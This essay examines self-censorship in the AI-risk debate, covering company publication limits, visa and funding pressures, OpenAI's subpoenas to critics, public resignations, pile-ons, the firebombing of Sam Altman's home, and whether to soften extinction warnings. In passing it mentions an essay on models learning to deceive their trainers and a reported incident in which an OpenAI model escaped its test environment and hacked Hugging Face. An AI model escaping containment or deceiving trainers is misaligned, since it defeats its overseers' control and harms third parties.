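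Staff have complained that review goes further than this. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for very advanced AI, left in October 2024 and gave the company's limits on publishing as one reason. He thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's, but he had come to find them too restrictive.

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the research team, had told colleagues when he left that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a message to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it also had a duty to work on solutions because it was putting AI into the world.

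At Google DeepMind, the dispute was mostly about competition. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The newspaper's sources said DeepMind had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear that it would look like an attack on a rival. Someone close to DeepMind said that it did not block papers on security flaws and routinely published them.

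None of these disputes was about extinction, and outsiders cannot read the drafts. A fair test is whether the reviewers would have cut the same passage if it had flattered the company. Removing the instructions for an attack but keeping the finding that it works protects the public, while removing the finding may protect only the company. Sceptics can face the same problem. If a company has publicised an experiment in which its model behaved alarmingly, a paper by one of its own researchers showing that the experiment was badly designed would embarrass it as much as a warning would. After one or two refusals, the researcher may stop proposing such papers, and the ones she never proposes will not appear on any list of blocked papers.

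### Visas and a small pool of employers

How much losing a job hurts someone depends on how quickly they can find another. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreigners, and someone on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after her job ends to leave the country, change her immigration status or find a new employer who will sponsor her. If her old employer was also helping her get permanent residence, she may have to start that application again.

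Suppose job offers reach her at random, on average once every 90 days. The chance that she gets none within 60 days is about 51% (*e*^(−60/90) ≈ 0.51). If half of the possible employers would avoid someone known for criticising her last company, offers come half as often and the chance rises to about 72%. For a web developer who can expect an offer every 30 days, the chance is about 14%, or 37% if half of the employers would avoid her. A citizen faces the same odds but does not risk having to move her family abroad.

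Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so someone whose skills are useful mainly for that work has few potential employers. A manager who reads a candidate's attack on her last employer may wonder whether she will write one about him, so criticism could hurt her chances even if the companies have no agreement to shun critics. Top researchers have more protection because they are scarce and companies compete hard for them. Critics can also find work outside the companies. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had named Kim its president by the time he sued xAI.

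Staff used to have more power when they acted together. In 2018 a petition with thousands of signatures helped push Google out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. A letter against Google's 2026 Pentagon contract drew close to 600 signatures, and later about a thousand, but did not stop the deal. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), an engineer who resigned over Maven blames this loss of power on lay-offs and the hope that AI can replace engineers. She also recalls that after Maven Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher who made similar points asked for anonymity, although Turner had criticised the same contract under his own name. Colleagues with similar opinions can differ in how they judge the risk of speaking publicly, or in how much they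 have to lose.

### Dependence on a few funders

Someone who leaves a company for a non-profit no longer answers to the company's managers, but still depends on funding. Much of the money for AI safety work outside companies and governments comes from a few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many of the donors and recipients have links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time.

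Concentrated funding can silence people even when donors are tolerant. Suppose a small organisation wants to publish an essay, and each of its donors has a 2% chance of taking offence and withdrawing. The expected loss is 2% of the budget whether it has one donor or ten equal ones. But with one donor, the organisation has a 2% chance of closing down, while with ten who decide independently, the chance of losing more than half the budget is practically zero. Even a slightly risk-averse director would feel much freer to publish with ten donors. Donors in a small field often know each other and take advice from the same people, however, so having ten of them gives less protection than it would if they decided independently.

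In January 2023 a group of people within the effective altruism (EA) movement published a long essay called *Doing EA Better* on the movement's main online forum. *Doing EA Better* argued, among other things, that EA relied too heavily on a few rich donors, and that it welcomed shallow criticism but had trouble with criticism of its basic assumptions and its distribution of power. The group said that many people agreed with much of the essay but had not said so publicly because they could lose their careers, their access to EA events and any chance of future grants. The group stayed anonymous for the same reasons.

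In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a paper that criticised how researchers study human extinction. They later wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators in disputes over the paper, including disputes about whether it would put off potential funders. Their account shows that people close to them feared the paper would harm funding, but not that any donor withdrew a grant.

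Some readers of *Doing EA Better* replied that the fear was exaggerated. They have a reasonable case, because in 2022 the movement had offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of itself, which would be strange if its leaders wanted to suppress criticism. The essay's authors could answer that a prize committee chooses which critics to reward, and that a prize is weak evidence about who will get a job two years later. Anonymity makes the dispute hard to settle. If nobody punished the authors, that might be because donors don't punish critics or because donors didn't know who the authors were.

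In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a $225,000 essay contest to test its own views about AI, and gave one of its prizes to an essay arguing that a central worry, that models would learn to deceive their trainers, had less than a 1% chance of coming true by default. Funders rarely pay people to argue that one of their main concerns is misplaced. A sceptic who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible might expect to do worse in these circles than someone who criticises how donors spend their money, but the prize is good evidence against that.

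A prize is easier to give than a salary, though. A researcher at a safety organisation who concludes that there is little danger undermines the case for her own job. A donor who then stops funding it is not necessarily punishing her, just as a cancer charity isn't punishing a scientist when it stops funding her because she has switched to studying earthquakes. But she can foresee losing the funding, so she has a reason to keep her doubts quiet whatever the donor's motive.

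Academics who worry about AI risk can face the reverse problem in an ordinary computer science department. Their grants and promotions depend on reviewers who may think human extinction from AI is too speculative to study. A panel that rejects such a proposal usually gives a scientific reason, and the applicant cannot tell whether it would have accepted equally speculative work on a more respectable topic. Tenure protects a professor's job but not her next grant, and her doctoral students have no tenure. This pressure has probably eased, because Britain's AI Security Institute and other public bodies now fund research on severe risks from AI. There is no good comparison of how often each camp loses funding for its opinions, so it is unclear which camp faces more pressure.

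### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can also put pressure on critics it neither employs nor funds. Encode, a non-profit with three full-time staff, campaigned for SB 53, the California law on AI safety, and supported Elon Musk's legal challenge to OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that in August 2025 OpenAI served two subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. One was addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin personally.

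Calvin made this public on 10 October, after SB 53 had become law. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports his accusation that OpenAI had used its fight with Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics while legislators were still debating the bill. He did not hand over any of the documents. The Verge's *OpenAI allegedly sent police to an AI regulation advocate’s door* (2025) highlighted how the subpoenas were delivered. The delivery may have been frightening, but sheriffs' deputies routinely deliver civil papers in the United States, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

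OpenAI had sent similar demands to other non-profits. Many asked for the name of everyone who had ever funded the group and for all its documents about OpenAI's restructuring, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (The Verge), and responding threatened to overwhelm some groups with paperwork and legal fees. One recipient was Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. He wrote that if OpenAI had asked only whether Musk funded him, he would gladly have answered "man I wish". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* (2025) reports that he suspected OpenAI wanted to keep critics busy while the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to approve the restructuring.

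The groups said such demands have a chilling effect on criticism. OpenAI denied trying to silence anyone. Kwon presented the subpoenas as ordinary fact-finding, and said OpenAI wanted to understand why Encode had joined Musk's challenge. That question was legitimate, because Musk was suing OpenAI while running a competitor, and a court might have wanted to know if he had secretly paid critics who appeared independent. But this is a much better reason to ask about Musk's money than to ask for every donor's name. Lawyers often begin with overly broad demands and expect to bargain, but a firm with hundreds of millions of users can afford that process far more easily than a group of three people.

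These critics kept speaking, and more loudly than before. Any chilling effect would be on others, such as a charity that had never criticised OpenAI and had now seen what might happen if it did. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the subpoenas helped to unsettle non-profit leaders. They were also uneasy about OpenAI's foundation, which shares all but one of its board members with the company. A charity that hopes for a grant from the foundation has a further reason to avoid criticising OpenAI. But leaders can be uneasy without withholding criticism, and nobody has counted how many groups withheld it.

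Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, replied to Calvin in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great", and added that he might be risking his whole career by saying so. He said that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to take part in debates on regulation, as The Decoder notes, but wrote that it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

OpenAI did not dismiss Achiam. In February 2026 it disbanded the small team he led and made him its chief futurist, but no public evidence links this to what he had posted. His fear may have been unfounded, or his seniority and the size of his audience may have protected him. If someone in his position thought that expressing mild doubt in public might end his career, a junior engineer could easily decide to say nothing. Some of his colleagues may not have known there was anything to object to. Steven Adler, a former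 OpenAI researcher quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15* (2025), suspected that almost nobody at the company had heard of the subpoenas.

### Leaving in order to speak

An employee can remove the threat of dismissal by resigning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, and wrote at the time that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider how his words affected Google. He did not accuse Google of silencing him, and said it had acted very responsibly. If he had held back before, he was censoring himself out of consideration for his employer, not because of a chilling effect. Resigning was also easier for him than for most engineers, because he had a career's savings and a worldwide reputation.

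Several people have since left AI companies with public warnings. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Someone who doesn't want another job in the industry has little to fear from its employers, and Sharma planned to study poetry and become "invisible", according to Tech Brew (2026).

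Jacob Coxon's post about his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 received over 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's post and about 1 million for Sharma's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet?*). Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had already turned against data centres, and warns that a large audience is not evidence that a claim is true.

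Coxon signed a public letter by name while still at Anthropic. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* (2026) says that he had never spoken publicly about his fears, which is accurate only if signing a letter doesn't count. Signing a shared letter is much safer than writing one's own accusation. More than 1,100 staff, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter that July asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A company can hardly punish a junior employee for agreeing with its founders. Coxon's resignation post went further, saying that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly.

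Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, all Anthropic researchers, then supported Coxon without resigning. Marks wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that senior staff tend to be the most worried. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". So safety researchers, at least, could evidently say such things and stay at Anthropic. They spoke up after somebody else had, which would not surprise Penney. They were also repeating a concern that Anthropic has always voiced publicly, so their example is weak evidence of what would happen to a colleague who said the danger was imaginary.

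Coxon's critics questioned his standing, his motives and his conclusions. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* (2026) complained that he was neither senior nor technically distinguished, had worked at Anthropic only briefly and had clearly joined intending to quit. His short stay is relevant, although he had spent three years in AI research across the two companies. The claim about his intentions is a guess. Other sceptics suspected marketing, since AI companies have sometimes played up the dangers of their products. Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Coxon denied his warning was a "marketing stunt". Anthropic would be unlikely to promote itself by having a researcher accuse it of irresponsibility shortly before its shares went on sale.

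Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, reportedly dismissed the warnings outright. He had previously called talk of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Nvidia would probably lose sales if governments slowed AI development, but that does not make him wrong. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. He later offered to help with the safety measures that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed.

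Delangue's comparison to a technician applies better to Coxon's forecast than to his account of his colleagues. Coxon told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance" of AI ending humanity in the near term, and experience of training models does not qualify anyone to estimate that probability. But he also said that his colleagues were frightened, and that some were thinking of buying rural property in case society became unstable. He may be a good witness to what his colleagues say even if he lacks the expertise to make that forecast.

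## Ridicule, harassment and pile-ons

Jacob Coxon had already given up his job, so his critics had no power over it. But public reaction can keep people quiet even when no employer or funder is involved. A researcher with a secure job and no shares to lose may still drop an essay because she dreads what strangers or old friends will say about it.

### Four kinds of hostile reaction

People who complain about how others treat their views on AI often fail to distinguish between disagreement, ridicule, pile-ons and harassment. Disagreement means disputing someone's claim or her argument for it, and it can be very blunt. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had frightened the public without telling people what to do. It is fair to ask anyone who predicts a disaster what people should do about it.

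Ridicule treats a view, or the person who holds it, as not worth answering. For example, some opponents of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, make fun of his hat. In a pile-on, many people criticise one person at once, though each may do so mildly. Harassment means sustained abuse, threats, or encouraging others to hurt someone.

Real cases often combine criticism of a person's character with disagreement about AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of moral dishonesty for building advanced AI while warning about it, and called him "deluded" about the power of current systems, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. The accusation of dishonesty is about Amodei's character, while calling him "deluded" is a harsh way of disagreeing with him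 about AI.

### How a pile-on silences people

Suppose a researcher posts her estimate of the risk of extinction, and 3,000 people each reply with a polite sentence explaining why it is far too high or far too low. At 20 seconds per reply, she would need nearly 17 hours to read them all. If only ten people had replied, she would have spent about three minutes reading and might have learned something. None of the 3,000 did anything wrong, but the total number of replies is harmful. No participant controls that total, and many never see it, so asking each person to be more polite would hardly help.

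Larger audiences also make threats more likely. If one in 10,000 people who reply sends a threat, someone with 200 replies has about a 2% chance of receiving at least one. With 20,000 replies, the chance is about 86%.

Ridicule and harassment may deter onlookers more than the target. The target has already spoken, which suggests she thought speaking was worth the reaction she expected. Many onlookers are less sure that it is. The target also receives private messages of support and perhaps thousands of new readers, while onlookers mainly see the public replies. And there are far more onlookers than targets. If 5,000 researchers are watching and 2% of them drop a post they would otherwise have written, the public loses 100 posts that no one can identify.

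This inference from incentives could be wrong, because an onlooker who sees the target become famous may feel encouraged. Surveys have found that abuse discouraged some climate and COVID-19 scientists from speaking publicly, but the respondents were mostly targets, not onlookers.

### Stigma in machine learning

Before 2023, a machine-learning researcher who worried about extinction had more to fear from colleagues than from strangers. David Krueger believes he was the second person to enter the field largely because of that worry. In *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), he recalls "laying low" when he began his master's at the University of Montreal in 2013, partly because he was still learning to program and partly because he did not know how people would react. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen once AI surpassed humans, he said that it would "eat the earth". Everyone looked at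 him as if he were crazy, and his explanation did not help.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide audience in 2014, and annoyed most AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, attributed the concern to people reading too much science fiction. Krueger told the laboratory's mailing list that he agreed more with the "alarmists". Bengio debated the question with him instead of silencing him. Of the 66 replies in the discussion, Krueger wrote 21 and Bengio wrote 11.

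Krueger writes that over the following years, virtually everyone he talked to about the risk mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. Researchers also dismissed more senior people. They discounted Bostrom for being a philosopher, and Stuart Russell, who had co-written the leading AI textbook, for representing an older kind of AI.

By 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say "That's cool" and describe their own research. He felt they were treating him like a cult member whose beliefs they would rather not hear about, but he says he still doesn't know what was going on. Some of them may have been uninterested. It was also reasonable in 2016 to think that human-level AI was a long way off, and people who thought so could find the subject dull without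 attaching any stigma to it.

Ridicule was still common outside the field in early 2023. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) describes the White House press secretary laughing at a question about whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone. That May, Bengio and hundreds of other experts signed a one-sentence statement, which Krueger says he initiated, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025 one of the field's leading conferences accepted a paper Krueger co-wrote, which argues that humanity faces an existential risk from gradually losing its influence to AI.

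By 2026 a researcher could talk about extinction from AI without seeming eccentric, but she might still face the newer accusation that such talk is a corporate scam. Krueger replies that research on AI safety is older than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The companies therefore did not invent the worry, though they could still exploit it. Some people who learned to keep quiet in 2014 may still do so from habit, even though the colleagues who laughed at them have changed their minds.

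### What people on each side have stopped saying

Krueger held back for a while and then argued about AI risk at every opportunity, but Yudkowsky does not seem to have held back at all. In 2023 he proposed an international ban on building superintelligent AI, and wrote in TIME that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) complains that opponents have since attributed the words "bombing datacenters" to him, and have even claimed that he wanted to use nuclear weapons. The first paraphrase is less outrageous than he suggests, since an airstrike is a kind of bombing, but it leaves out the treaty and the governments enforcing it, and readers could easily think he was recommending terrorism. He responded by explaining the policy again in even plainer words.

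The AI researcher François Chollet described "AI doomers" as an "eschatological" cult, meaning one preoccupied with the end of the world, in posts covered by The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. He applied the same label to people who expect AI to bring paradise. He objected partly because of the harm to believers, some of whom had told him they had stopped saving for retirement.

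People who are less worried, or who work with AI companies, face accusations about their motives. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the newsletter writer Zvi, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, asks others in his camp to stop accusing people of acting in bad faith to win favour with the companies. He names Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, as a frequent target, and says he gets the same treatment. Someone who had moved from donor-funded research to an AI start-up was accused of being a "sellout" and a "traitor", and replied that none of the donors' money had gone into the new company. None of the three seems to have withdrawn from the debate.

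Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted the AI industry's claims for its technology and has also urged regulation, reported that one investor had called for violence against him and another had lied about him. In the post, which Zvi quotes, Marcus took this as a sign that his opponents were "feeling the heat". The threat evidently came from someone with money in AI rather than someone afraid of it.

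In *I Think I’m Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, the programmer Glyph decides to stop arguing about generative AI, calling the argument a "nightmare quagmire" and giving other tired sceptics permission to leave it too. Glyph had been arguing about whether the technology is useful, not about extinction, and stopped because the fruitless quarrels were exhausting, not out of fear of abuse.

In *The "Mark Fuentes" Article Is Libelous*, Émile Torres alleges two years of harassment and threats, and blames the effective altruism movement. Torres criticises longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among our most important duties, and is not clearly a sceptic about AI risk. The pseudonymous article Torres is responding to accused Torres of harassing other people, which Torres denies. Its author condemns the threats and denies any part in them. The threats reportedly came from anonymous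 accounts, so an outsider can't tell who sent them.

These accounts cannot show how often abuse silences people, because those who write essays about their treatment have not gone silent, and several of them argue in public for a living. A doctoral student who deleted a draft after watching what happened to Yudkowsky or Marcus would probably not publish an essay about it. The sceptics' testimony is also less direct, because in none of these cases did abuse from people worried about AI clearly stop a sceptic from saying that the danger is small. Such silencing may be rare, or the people silenced may keep quiet about it.

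### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Federal officials allege that when police arrested him he was carrying a document that referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

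Within days, people were arguing over who was to blame. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "the doomers" to look at what they had "helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticised "incendiary rhetoric" about AI without singling out a camp. Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

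The accused man had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. According to Zvi, none explicitly called for violence and the man had no formal role in the group. PauseAI and other safety organisations condemned the attack, but Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that PauseAI and the more radical Stop AI still had to answer questions about the accused man.

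Supporters of AI also had reason to be afraid. Days earlier, someone had fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who backed a data centre, and he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. Princeton researchers counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. But Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence at that point. The "attacks" in the headline include a second incident two days after the first, in which police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm. OpenAI said that incident had nothing to do with Altman.

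Zvi reproduces complaints that a local newspaper printed Altman's address and a photograph of his house while reporting the second incident. Altman can afford guards, but a junior researcher or campaigner may not be able to, and after reading that story might reasonably wonder whether a newspaper would print similar details about her.

Five months after the attack, Coxon and Evan Hubinger were both warning of extinction under their own names. If the attack made prominent people warier of talking about it, the effect did not last. Less prominent people may have reacted differently.

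### Whether to tone down the warnings

The argument for restraint is that among the millions of people who hear that a few companies are about to kill everyone, some will be unstable, and one of them may conclude that violence is justified. Agustín Covarrubias, who runs a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, does not blame the safety community for the attack but accepts that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* describes an earlier case in which a co-founder of Stop AI abandoned the group's commitment to non-violence. He had argued that almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to kill every living thing on earth. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) concludes that people should keep discussing the risks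 but drop the apocalyptic framing.

Some people who call for restraint want it from the industry too. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said doomers' ideas "do have consequences" but also asked industry leaders to moderate their language (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* points to executives such as Elon Musk, who has called AI an existential risk to civilisation. If stark warnings are dangerous, it makes little sense to demand silence only from people outside the industry.

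Yudkowsky replies that society should not let "any madman" decide what others may say about important matters. He says every large movement has some mentally ill followers, so its leaders can plead for peace, as he does, but can't guarantee it. He also argues that violence would not work, however certain people are that AI is dangerous. Another executive would replace Altman, other companies would buy the same chips, and only a worldwide ban would help.

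Some readers were not satisfied with the essay. One pointed out that an attacker might hope to buy time by removing Altman, which the essay's puppy example doesn't address. Another suggested that he might hope to frighten others out of the race. A third, who had reviewed the research, was 80% confident that violent protests don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire. The moral case against firebombing people's houses is much stronger than the empirical one, and campaigners would do well to lead with it.

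PauseAI argues that people are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful channels for their fears, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026). The argument serves PauseAI's interests and nobody has tested it, but it is plausible, because someone who already expects to die will not be reassured when respectable people stop mentioning the risk.

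Taunts make it even harder for worried people to speak. Zvi and Yudkowsky both describe opponents who say that anyone who truly expected extinction would be bombing data centres. By this reasoning, campaigners who condemn violence must be insincere and those who don't are dangerous, so they can avoid both charges only by saying nothing about extinction.

Zvi proposes a sensible compromise in which campaigners stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", or saying that they brought an attack on themselves, even if the campaigners think it is true. They could still make any claim about cause and effect, including "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". This would reduce the danger only somewhat, because an angry listener can still get from such a claim to the accusation on his own. Little would be lost, though, because listeners can judge whether AI is likely to kill them without hearing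 that its developers are evil, whereas they do need to hear the prediction to assess it. The same rule should apply to enthusiasts who call anyone delaying AI a murderer because AI might cure diseases.

People who follow Zvi's advice are censoring themselves, but it is hard to see anything wrong with that.

### Criticism and chilling effects

People sometimes say their speech has been chilled when somebody has only criticised it. Critics are speaking too, and a rule that protected every forecaster from harsh reviews would silence the reviewers. The complaint is also flattering to make, because it presents a lost argument as persecution.

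A reader can assess such a complaint by asking what lawful thing somebody held back and, if there is an answer, whether a good reply would have removed the harm that person feared. The harm from honest criticism mostly disappears when the target has a good answer, and if she has none, she probably deserves to lose some credibility. A threat, or 17 hours of replies, is just as bad for someone whose argument is perfect. A good reply is one that would satisfy a fair-minded reader, since opponents may never be satisfied and nearly everyone overrates their own replies.

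Forlini's column was ordinary disagreement, because Coxon could have answered it by proposing a policy. Yudkowsky's opponents treated him unfairly by continuing to misquote him after being corrected, but they did not chill his speech, because he held nothing back. A sceptic about AI risk has no grounds for complaint if colleagues who worry about it keep asking for her evidence. If they call her a shill instead, she can't answer them with an argument about AI, because they are no longer talking about AI. Her speech has been chilled if she then turns down an invitation to speak because she expects more such accusations.

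Krishnan's remark is harder to judge because he worked for the White House. The government has power over research grants, visas and prosecutions, which no reply to him could remove, and an official who says that a group has helped to incite an attempted murder may frighten people whose work that power could affect. But he announced no measure against anyone, and officials are entitled to opinions. The most prominent targets of his remark answered him publicly and at length, though a foreign doctoral student who agreed with them might have hesitated to do so.

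## Saying less in order to persuade

Some people say less about AI risk than they believe because they expect a milder message to persuade more people. They censor themselves to keep an official's attention or their colleagues' trust, and may not fear any penalty. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how researchers worried about AI long preferred to talk privately with executives and policymakers rather than to the public.

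### The case for moderation

The argument for moderation assumes that audiences discount alarming claims. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs and children did best and extinction came last. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

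This method only ranks messages against each other, so the one that comes last may still persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues were also looking for messages that would get the public to demand regulation, which is a different aim from telling people how large the danger is. In an older survey, 59% of the public agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common objection, raised by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. People can think that without finding the idea of extinction ridiculous.

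Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which did not convince conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then found catastrophe much more plausible. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not fully explain the difference.

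The July participants supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants the rules therefore has good reason not to mention extinction. But Engagious recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, and only later saying that AI could threaten humanity by itself. This supports delaying the alarming claim, which is a much smaller concession than leaving it out.

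The case for saying less also assumes that credibility is limited. One researcher who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development later thought the letter premature, and worried that early calls for a pause use up political will that a later one might need. Even an accurate forecaster can lose credibility. If she correctly says that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe within ten years, there is an 80% chance that the decade will pass without one, in which case many people will remember her warning as a false alarm.

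Understatement can also damage credibility. An expert who talks to a legislator only about bioweapons this year may exasperate them next year by saying that everyone is likely to die.

Finally, moderates argue that insiders can do more good if their bosses trust them. An engineer who persuades her company to delay one dangerous model might reduce the risk more than by writing a hundred essays, but she can't persuade managers who have stopped inviting her to meetings. This premise is the hardest to check, because private persuasion usually leaves no public trace whether it works or not.

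### Soares's case for plain speaking

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that people who fear extinction should say so plainly, especially if they work in policy. He writes that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so they will treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He also thinks people can tell when someone presents a lesser worry in place of her real one, and that this makes them suspicious.

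Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which he thinks people can do politely. For example, a speaker can tell a senator that they can still work together on other things even if the senator disagrees. Soares objects when people who believe the danger is substantial call it a "tail risk" or say it deserves attention even if the chance is very small.

Soares's most striking evidence comes from a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but they softened their message, and the boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

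Soares also cites the reception of his book. He and Yudkowsky sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective, since most politicians and most people working in AI declined to comment. Praising a book is also easier than voting for the ban it recommends. Some of the politicians who declined praised the book privately, which suggests that they were censoring themselves as well.

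Soares and a friend disagree about SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares had wanted the bill to name the threat of extinction explicitly, and thought politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He concedes that the veto fits both views. He also recalls, without much confidence, that he expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. A legislator who wants a law this year could reasonably prefer the version more likely to pass.

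One critic replied that people find it annoying when a speaker treats a disputed claim as obvious, and that the dinner shows which beliefs officials accept, not how best to express them. The critic thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that congressional staff had already received him well in 2023, and that blunt speakers had helped change minds since then. Both causes probably contributed, but anecdotes can't show how much each mattered.

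*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closer to a test. Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a physicist there, and questions from the audience. The 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event estimated the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them.

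These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and they started with far higher estimates than most AI researchers give. The blunt talk did not repel them, but nobody gave a milder talk to a similar audience, so the result does not show whether bluntness worked better than moderation.

Campaigners have had some success with blunt messages too. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings in which the group told British lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction and asked them to take a public stance. The group has since briefed more than 150 and says that over 100 UK lawmakers support its campaign. Hearing about extinction clearly did not stop these lawmakers from engaging, though supporting a campaign commits them to little, and those who agree to such a meeting may be unusually receptive.

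A former PauseAI worker had expected people who joined over other issues, such as copyright, to become concerned about extinction later. PauseAI got its material shared in a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art, but received no response. The worker now wants PauseAI to emphasize extinction in everything it does. This was only one failed attempt, and perhaps the artists didn't want to join a campaign to pause AI.

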